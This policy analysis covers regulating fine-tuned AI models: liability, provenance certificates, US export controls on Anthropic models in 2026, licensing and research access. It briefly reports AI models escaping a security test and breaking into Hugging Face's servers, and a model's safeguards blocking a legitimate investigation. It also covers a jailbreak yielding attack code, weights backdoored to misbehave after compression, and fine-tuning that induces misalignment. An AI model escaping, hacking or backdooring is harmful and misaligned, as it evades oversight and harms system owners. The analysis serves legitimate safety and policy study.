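| Hacker and Holweg | Over a third of the compute, or a major new risk | Only if its check reveals the risk | Proposal |
| Williams and colleagues | Knowingly weakened safeguards, or reason to suspect unacceptable risk | Probably not, unless it runs tests | Proposal |
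| SB 53 | The developer's compute exceeds 10^26 operations | No | In force |
| SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No | Vetoed in 2024 |

China's filing rules have no such threshold and appear to require a full filing for any fine-tuned model that a company offers to the public.

### Who pays when a modified model causes harm

Suppose the assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a nurse follows the advice, and the patient is injured. The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability, so staying below the one-third threshold gives the supplier no protection from a claim.

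The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to an assistant sold before then.

A patient who sues under the directive has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or damage to reputation, which Hacker and Holweg leave to national law.

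Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. This new manufacturer isn't liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect. The modification also restarts the time limit for claims, which is normally ten years. If the supplier had fine-tuned a closed model on the developer's machines, the developer might have trouble arguing that the change was outside its control.

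The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should provide the definition, so that everyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. That would be simpler, but if courts also used the one-third indicator, hardly any fine-tuning would count as substantial.

Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Courts have good reason to prefer this test for fine-tuned models, because it depends on danger rather than the amount of work. A large drop in refusals could meet the test.

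Researchers have known since at least 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. If the developer's risk assessment mentions this, a supplier that fine-tunes the model could argue that its modification was foreseen and therefore not substantial. The developer would then have to explain why it released a model whose safeguards it expected customers to weaken. It could defend that decision much more easily if it had given customers a clear warning and instructions for testing the model after fine-tuning.

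The directive probably covers the hospital's supplier in any case, because the supplier sells a finished product under its own name. The definition matters more to a firm that sells only a fine-tuned or compressed model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it would not usually apply to a hobbyist who uploads an altered model.

National negligence law covers other kinds of harm and other defendants, including a hospital that used the assistant carelessly. Here the victim usually has to prove fault. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat companies that modify language models similarly. If so, a registry's warning about a flaw in the base model would make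 it harder for the supplier to claim ignorance.

Companies can divide some of these costs by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that a developer could limit what its customers may change, or make them reimburse any fine that results from their breach. Such a contract doesn't stop the patient from suing the developer.

These terms are also hard to use with open-weight models. To benefit from the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer has to let anyone modify the model freely. The Commission accepts proportionate limits on dangerous uses, but a clause requiring safety tests after every fine-tuning might count as a restriction on modification, and a developer that included one could lose the exemptions.

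### Certificates as evidence

Hacker and Holweg would find the source of a fault by running the same tests on the original and the modified model. Suppose an expert asks each model the nurse's question 1,000 times. If the original gives the dangerous dose twice and the modified model gives it 40 times, the modification probably caused the fault. If both give it about 40 times, the original already had the fault. If the original already had a serious problem and the supplier made it worse, both companies may be liable. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

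Comparing only the first and last versions can mislead a court. The assistant was fine-tuned and compressed, possibly by different firms, so the expert also needs the version in between. Even with all three versions, a fault may have been introduced before the step at which it appears. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well until someone compresses them, and a court relying on a simple comparison would then blame the compression firm.

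The hashes in a certificate can show that the expert is testing the right files. But nobody can recreate a model from its hash, so someone has to keep each version for as long as a patient might sue. Hacker and Holweg's repository would store the original models. The supplier and the compression firm would have to store their own versions.

The same record can help one party and hurt another:

| Record | Whom it could help | Whom it could hurt |
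|---|---|---|
| Hash of the original weights, with test results | The developer, by showing what it released | The developer, if those weights have the same fault |
| Signed account of the fine-tuning | The developer, by showing that someone else changed the model | The supplier, who can't easily deny the change later |
| Safety tests of the final version | The supplier, as evidence of care | The supplier, if it saw bad results and sold the model anyway |
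| Signed account of the compression | The compression firm, if the fault was already present | The compression firm, if it left out the fine-tuning |
| The hospital's log of checks and warnings | The hospital, if it acted on them | The hospital, if it ignored a warning |

The patient benefits most from having any record at all, because it identifies the companies involved. A court would still have to decide whether the record was true.

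The revised directive makes it risky for the supplier to try to protect itself by keeping no written records. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be true. A supplier with no test results would have very little evidence to rebut such a presumption.

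## Government licences for access to powerful models

A licence would require the hospital's supplier to get a government's permission before fine-tuning a model, whereas liability law lets it go ahead and answer for the result later. No jurisdiction appears to require a licence for fine-tuning as such. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI, including six American state bills. The duties common to all nine are to assess a model's risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework.

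China comes closest to licensing access to powerful models. Its full filing is in effect a permit to offer a fine-tuned model to the public, but fine-tuning the model requires no permission.

Governments have done more to control who may use a model than who may fine-tune it. A nurse, for example, needs to ask the hospital's assistant questions but has no reason to retrain it. The main case so far of a government restricting use was in the United States and lasted less than three weeks.

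### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, a letter from the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

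*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account of the government's reasons from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

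Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, saying the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It later tested other models on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written attack code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter gave no technical details to compare it with.

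On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

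The June letter did not mention fine-tuning, as far as the published accounts show. A Canadian nurse would have needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question, but if Anthropic had offered fine-tuning, an American firm could have trained the model on any data without one.

### Is access to a model an export?

American export law governs what companies send abroad. It also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, without public consultation, and has often done so for chips going to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the June order, which covered every foreign national in the world, as unprecedented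 in its breadth.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a weak justification for barring Canadian civilians.

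A user also probably receives nothing the law counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends text, gets text back and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had advised in three official opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

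Commerce's best reply is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the model through distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Another argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some answers, such as working attack code, may themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

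Export law fits weights much better than it fits access to a hosted model, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users of Fable 5, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service, like those who only send questions to a model, never receive its weights. Export law is therefore about as weak a basis for licensing hosted fine-tuning as it is for licensing questions to a model. A government that wanted to license hosted fine-tuning would need a new statute.

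An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument.

### Checking nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a payment card suggests where a user is, but not which passport they hold. Even a passport would not have been enough, because lawful permanent residents carry foreign passports but the export rules do not treat them as foreign. With business customers, a developer usually sees the company's account and not the employee using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish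 users' nationality.

The second letter avoided the problem by naming organisations and covering their foreign staff. This is feasible because developers already know how to verify an organisation, but it leaves each approved organisation to vet its own employees and will not keep out a hostile one.

Identity checks would be easier for fine-tuning than for ordinary use. Far fewer people want to fine-tune a model than to talk to one, and a training job can wait a day while someone reads the application, whereas a chatbot has to answer within seconds. The checks have to exist before the licensing rule takes effect. Otherwise the developer must either break the law or shut out everyone, including the people the government wants to let in.

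### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration issued an earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 to control exports of chips and model weights. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country (Federal Register, 2025). One stated reason was that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards more easily. The rule put no new limits on use through an API, so a foreign company could still have fine-tuned a model on the developer's servers.

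The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that this total included later fine-tuning. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^24, only the derivative would have needed a licence.

Open-weight models were exempt from the export licence requirement. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, so was any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. A company could therefore have privately fine-tuned a mid-sized open-weight model and sent the result abroad without a licence. The exemption would have covered more models each time someone published a larger one, which is sensible because there is little point in guarding weights when better ones are free. But because it was based on compute rather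 than danger, it would also have covered a mid-sized model that someone had fine-tuned to break into computers.

Under the US rule described in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), officials would normally have refused licences except for 18 partner countries, such as Germany and Japan. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

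### Checks on cloud customers

Most people who fine-tune a large model rent the chips, so a government can also regulate access through the companies that rent them out. American chip export rules now do this in part. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling certain Nvidia chips to China, with conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that an exporter must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list the intended remote users in China and certain other countries. Fenwick, another law firm, adds that the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed to the government.

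That last condition is unusual because it still applies to the weights after training, and it seems to cover fine-tuned weights too. A chain of signed records would be a natural way to show compliance.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give companies from China and other listed countries remote use of large amounts of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers, and inability to answer counts as a warning sign. Using the remote access to train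 models for companies from those countries also requires a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The legal doubt from June also applies here. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export regulations.

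The rule targets the training of large models and will miss nearly all fine-tuning. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, eight chips could fine-tune a model of 70 billion weights on 20,000 medical consultations in about 22 minutes. At the same speed, 750 chips could train a model of 8 billion weights from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in four weeks. A threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning job would also cover a huge number of ordinary cloud customers.

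### De facto licensing

Some critics think the United States already licenses powerful models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this case most fully. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with officials. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch around 8 July. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such releases but did not publish it.

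The think tank argues that no company will treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It also fears favouritism, since a president could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Anthropic was already in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon, which made such suspicion hard to dispel.

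The best argument for the government's approach is that it can respond faster than Congress can legislate if a dangerous ability is discovered only after a model's release. Critics accept much of this argument. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, and Anthropic said in its June statement that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Just Security notes that without broader safety rules, one-off private letters may be the only tool the Commerce Department has.

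The stronger objections are about procedure. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria he would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Anthropic could hardly prepare a good application without being told the criteria for approval.

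Sudden withdrawal also causes problems abroad. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, argues that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt people who defend computer systems. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana began advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the Anthropic and GPT-5.6 releases, but two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. Both decisions were about who could use a model and did not settle who could fine-tune one.

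### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would replace private letters with a defined procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary could close a developer's fine-tuning service while still letting everyone use the model.

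A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A company that broke an order would risk a fine of $10 million a day.

Orders would automatically extend to fine-tuned, compressed, pruned or merged versions of the restricted model. They would also cover later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This second rule would be hard to enforce because tests of descent are poor at identifying which model's outputs were used in training. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but probably not someone who had independently fine-tuned a downloaded copy.

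The bill also treats a new fine-tuning service, like the release of a model's weights, as a possible "substantial modification" of the model. The developer would have to disclose the change if it was significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but would still decide whether to open the service and to whom.

These terms are a clear improvement on the June letter, but they have two gaps. First, courts could not review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge considering whether the facts supported it. Second, the bill would make its procedure mandatory only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could argue that the June letter rested on a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and send another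 one.

| Rule | What it controls | Effect on fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Services offered to the public | None on the training itself | In force |
| 2025 weights control | Sending the largest closed models' weights abroad | Would have limited foreign modifiers who needed the weights | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| January 2026 chip rule | Sales of certain chips to China | Limits who may receive weights trained on them | Issued |
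| June 2026 letter | Foreign nationals' access to two models | None, apart from excluding foreign customers | Withdrawn 30 June 2026 |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chips for large-scale remote use by companies from listed countries | Very little below about 750 chips | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | An order could suspend it | Bill |

### What a fine-tuning licence would contain

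None of these rules is a fine-tuning licence, but between them they supply most of the parts. A workable version might look like this:

| Part | Possible term | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a listed closed model, on the developer's servers or from a copy of the weights | The 2025 control, which left out open-weight models |
| Applicant checks | The organisation, its owners and a named person in charge | The annex of 26 June and the November ownership checks |
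| Permitted purpose | One project, with a stated kind of data and group of users | The FRONTIER Act's limits by person and purpose |
| Security | No transfer of the derivative's weights to undisclosed parties | The January 2026 chip rule |
| Testing | The same safety tests before and after training, tied to the weights by hash | Proposals for sharing compliance between developers and modifiers |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a hearing within 30 days, then a court | The FRONTIER Act, with earlier access to a judge |
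| Expiry | One year, or sooner if the developer retires the base model | The 2025 rule's one-year chip licences |

The hardest part is deciding what should trigger the licence requirement. A compute threshold would not work, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute and can ruin a model's safeguards. It makes more sense to list specific base models based on published tests of their abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A closed model should come off the list once an open-weight model of similar ability is available, because the licence no longer keeps that ability from anyone. The 2025 control applied the same logic to compute. At the end of 2026, with open-weight models close behind the leaders in some areas, the list would probably be short.

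A licence requirement also needs a company that can enforce it. The developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job that has no licence number, and secure hardware could do the same for encrypted weights on a customer's machines. Nobody can refuse unlicensed fine-tuning once the weights have been downloaded without such protection, so a ban on fine-tuning open-weight models would be very hard to enforce.

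If the developer signed a provenance certificate for each licensed job and included the licence number, an inspector could check whether the applicant did what it had asked to do. If the licence expired, the developer would know which derivative model to stop serving.

### A university laboratory

Suppose a professor and five doctoral students, three of them foreign nationals without permanent residence, want to repeat the insecure-code experiment on a listed closed model. Under a rule like the June letter, those three would need a licence from the Commerce Department to take part. The scheme above would instead require the university to apply once, name the group and answer for its conduct.

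The testing requirement would cause more trouble, because the researchers want to produce a misaligned model, and a licence that required every derivative to pass a safety test would forbid the experiment. The licence should instead forbid them to release any derivative that fails, and let the named researchers study it on the developer's servers.

Requiring approval for each dataset would be nearly as bad. Domingues and colleagues used thirteen training sets in their study of misalignment, and a laboratory that had to wait 30 days for each in turn would need more than a year. The licence should cover a project and describe the range of data. Researchers should have to apply again only if they move into a more dangerous field, such as virology. A small group would also need a short form and no fee, since it has no compliance department.

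Even a perfect licence would not oblige the developer to offer fine-tuning, and a government permit would not reopen OpenAI's service.

### A foreign company

If the hospital and its supplier were in Brazil, the 2025 control would have allowed the supplier to use consultation records to fine-tune a listed American model on the developer's servers, but officials would normally have refused to let the weights go to Brazil. Under the June letter, both the supplier and the nurses would have needed a licence just to use the model.

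A fine-tuning licence should keep the 2025 control's distinction between access to a model and possession of its weights. If the weights stay with the developer, the main risks are that the supplier lies about its purpose or damages the safeguards, and the developer's own checks are a better guide to both than the supplier's nationality. If the supplier wants a copy of the weights, the government has a much better reason to be strict, because it could never get them back. It could require secure hardware or refuse the licence.

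If a company from a restricted country bought a supplier after it had been licensed, the original check would no longer be valid. The supplier should therefore have to report the sale and stop training until officials had reviewed it.

The licence would also have to cover the people who use the fine-tuned model. The supplier could describe them as clinical staff at named hospitals, so officials would not have to collect each person's passport. Because the supplier may find it hard to bring a case in an American court, the developer should be able to appeal on its behalf.

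Confusing access with fine-tuning would do the most harm when a licence is revoked. If officials came to distrust the supplier, they could stop its training jobs the same day with little disruption. Switching off the hospital's assistant would be more disruptive, so unless the derivative itself is dangerous, the hospital should have a few months to replace it and the nurses should be told in advance.

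## Effects on research, competition and openness

Most people who fine-tune a model do not intend to misuse it, but they too would have to spend time and money on licences, identity checks and certificates. Researchers have a particular complaint, because some of the findings that prompted calls to regulate fine-tuning came from outsiders who had fine-tuned a closed model.

### Findings that needed a closed model

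The discovery of emergent misalignment depended on OpenAI letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein later found the effect consistently in only two open-weight models, both too large for most university groups to train on their own machines. A team limited to small open-weight models might well have missed the effect. Researchers also discovered subliminal learning largely through experiments on OpenAI's models.

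A fine-tuning service doesn't give researchers everything they need. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't try early stopping on GPT-4o, because they had no access to its checkpoints, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its original value instead. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task.

Researchers can now study many questions with large open-weight models instead of closed ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights through Tinker, which lets customers keep the weights they train. Training on insecure code made all four models less aligned. The comparison between companies is imperfect because the GPT models had all their weights retrained and the Qwen models only an adapter, but researchers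 could still run the Qwen half of the study if OpenAI ended its fine-tuning service.

Other safety research can be done without closed models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports on Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on examples of behaviour that was right in its own setting but wrong in another. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2% on questions about privacy. Each training example was acceptable by itself, so a developer who screened them one by one would have found nothing to block.

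Researchers can't tell whether a particular closed model has a fault by studying open-weight models, and most of the public uses closed models. When OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, outsiders will lose their main way of checking how its models respond to training, unless the company gives some of them special access.

### Access under the EU's code of practice

The EU has taken some steps towards requiring such access. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk and addresses outside testers in two places.

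Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must have qualified outsiders test it, unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the company can't find suitable testers. The testers should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get enough time, such as 20 business days, which the code says suits most tests. The code doesn't list fine-tuning as part of testers' access, but elsewhere it names fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's full abilities, so a tester could reasonably ask for it.

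After releasing a model, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its least restricted one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable to a researcher with unfavorable findings. However, this part of the code doesn't mention fine-tuning, and the company chooses the evaluators by its own published criteria.

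The code leaves open what "appropriate" access means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, testers can only question the model. At the middle level they can also fine-tune it on their own data without filters, and at the highest they can inspect and alter its internal workings. The paper considers the lowest level a match for what the code calls "best practice". If so, a company could meet that standard without letting anyone fine-tune its model. Companies have also been slow to give testers more time. According to the paper, the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

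Developers have reason to be cautious, because someone who can fine-tune a model without filters may learn how to get round its safeguards, and those methods would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting what each tester sees and using confidentiality agreements.

Even generous access for evaluators would suit some kinds of research better than others. Under the code, evaluators look for dangers already listed, and a testing team should have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work. A student who wants to train a model on flawed software code to see what happens would find it harder to say in advance which risk the experiment will measure.

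### Concentration of power

Whoever decides who may fine-tune a model also has some control over who can build products on it, study it and compete with its developer. For example, OpenAI withdrew its service from customers for commercial reasons, and the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June.

Supporters of open weights think these are reasons not to depend on closed models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, warns that a few closed models create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a handful of providers. The letter had 25 signatories at first, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) later counted 235, including Amazon and OpenAI. Many signatories sell chips, computing time or software to people who run open models, while Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, makes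 its money from closed ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the charge about power in August. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he agreed AI tends to concentrate power but blamed the technology, because models improve as developers spend more on them. He argued that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. He wants rules that also constrain the leading developers, and supports a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

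Open weights spread the ability to fine-tune widely, because a small firm can adapt a large downloaded model in under an hour on rented chips. They don't do the same for building new frontier models, which few can afford with or without open weights.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences in America. Kahn (2026) replies in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the worry that regulation would slow growth. But an industry can thrive with only three firms in it, so the reply doesn't answer the worry that regulation would concentrate power.

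Defenders of vetting argue that giving approved users access opens up models that would otherwise stay closed to everyone. The EU code lists such access among its examples of safety measures, along with expanding access gradually as experience accumulates.

Whether vetting widens access depends on what the developer would have done without it. Anthropic would probably not have released Claude Mythos 5 to the general public, so a list of trusted partners gave more people access. But any paying customer could once fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano, and an approval process for that would only have kept people out. A developer that introduces vetting should have to explain whether it widens or narrows access.

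Approval also has to come before people need it, because a company under attack can't wait two weeks for someone to check its registration papers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a closed commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

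### Compliance costs for small firms

Signing a model costs almost nothing because the software is free and hashing it takes little computing power. Testing, legal advice and storing old versions cost much more, and a small firm pays nearly as much for them as a large one.

If a buyer requires an outside evaluation that takes two people 20 business days, at an illustrative rate of $1,000 a day each, it costs $40,000. That is 8% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $500,000 and 0.008% for one that takes in $500 million. The EU code asks for evaluations of this length only for the most advanced models, but a rule that required them of every modifier would drive many small firms out of the market. A short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would take perhaps an afternoon.

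Lawmakers can exempt small firms or weaker models. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports and ask the EU's AI Office for help. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

An exemption for weaker models would miss many of the small developers it is meant to help. A two-person firm that fine-tunes Kimi K3 has a very capable model, even though it did little of the work of building it. An exemption for small firms would cover that firm, but it would also cover someone working alone who strips out the safeguards. It would be better to base the duty on what each developer does. Everyone who publishes a derivative could name the base model and sign the files, anyone who sells one could run the short test, and only those who change a very capable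 model's safeguards or dangerous abilities would need an outside evaluation.

Certificates could even help small firms. A hospital may buy from a large company because it knows the name. A signed record of a model's history, with test results, would give an unknown supplier another way to earn the hospital's trust.

A ban on open-weight models would hurt these firms far more than any certificate. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups, called such a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

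### Movement to foreign models

Companies and researchers who dislike their own country's rules can often download a foreign model instead. The signatories of Nvidia's letter warned that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas. At the time, the Trump administration was considering action against open models after the release of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

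Much of the movement has already happened. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked new derivatives on Hugging Face by the base model that each uploader declared:

| Origin of the base model | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Europe | 58% (January 2024) | 4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen alone | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
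| Meta alone | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |

The February figure may overstate Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released a new version that month. From May 2025 onwards, Qwen's share was at least 40%. The figures count each model under the country of the base model's maker, so a version of Qwen fine-tuned by a Texan firm counts as Chinese. They exclude models that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer.

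Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 82,506 of Google's models and, going by the ratio it gives, about 58,000 of Meta's. Alibaba counts over 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026), so the totals depend heavily on the method of counting. Scientists have also moved towards Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers that relied on a single family of models and found that Chinese ones made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7% of these papers.

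Strict rules can't explain this, because the United States had no licence for fine-tuning and almost no limits on open weights while it was happening. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and note that Meta has released few models in the past year. They also point out that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, since most people pick the best model available. The figures show that users who wanted to move to foreign models would have alternatives and could switch easily, but they don't show that regulation drives users abroad.

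The number of customers who would leave American developers depends on whom a rule covers. If the rule required only American developers to vet everyone who fine-tunes their models, a customer could avoid vetting by choosing a Chinese model such as Qwen. If it instead required a certificate for any model sold to a hospital, the supplier would need one whether it started from Qwen or Llama.

Users who switch from Meta's or Google's models to Alibaba's Qwen may get less safety information. In the 500 model cards that Chae and colleagues examined, Meta and Google used many more safety terms than Alibaba. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it. Counting words is a crude measure of care, but it suggests that anyone who modifies Qwen will have to do more of the safety checking themselves.

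### What a certificate gives away

A seller's customers and competitors both want to know which data, suppliers and earlier models went into its product. Suppose the hospital's supplier publishes a certificate that names its compression firm, three other hospitals that provided consultation records, and a rival's model used to write practice cases. Competitors would then have a list of customers to approach. The three hospitals may face questions from their patients, and the rival may have grounds to sue if its terms forbid using the model this way.

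Replacing dataset names with hashes only partly conceals which datasets a firm used. An outsider can hash every public dataset and look for a match, and if two firms' certificates contain the same hash, readers can tell that the firms share a source. The supplier can prevent both by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it and giving the number only to an auditor. But then other buyers can't tell that their models used the same faulty dataset, so this method makes sense for private records and not for public ones.

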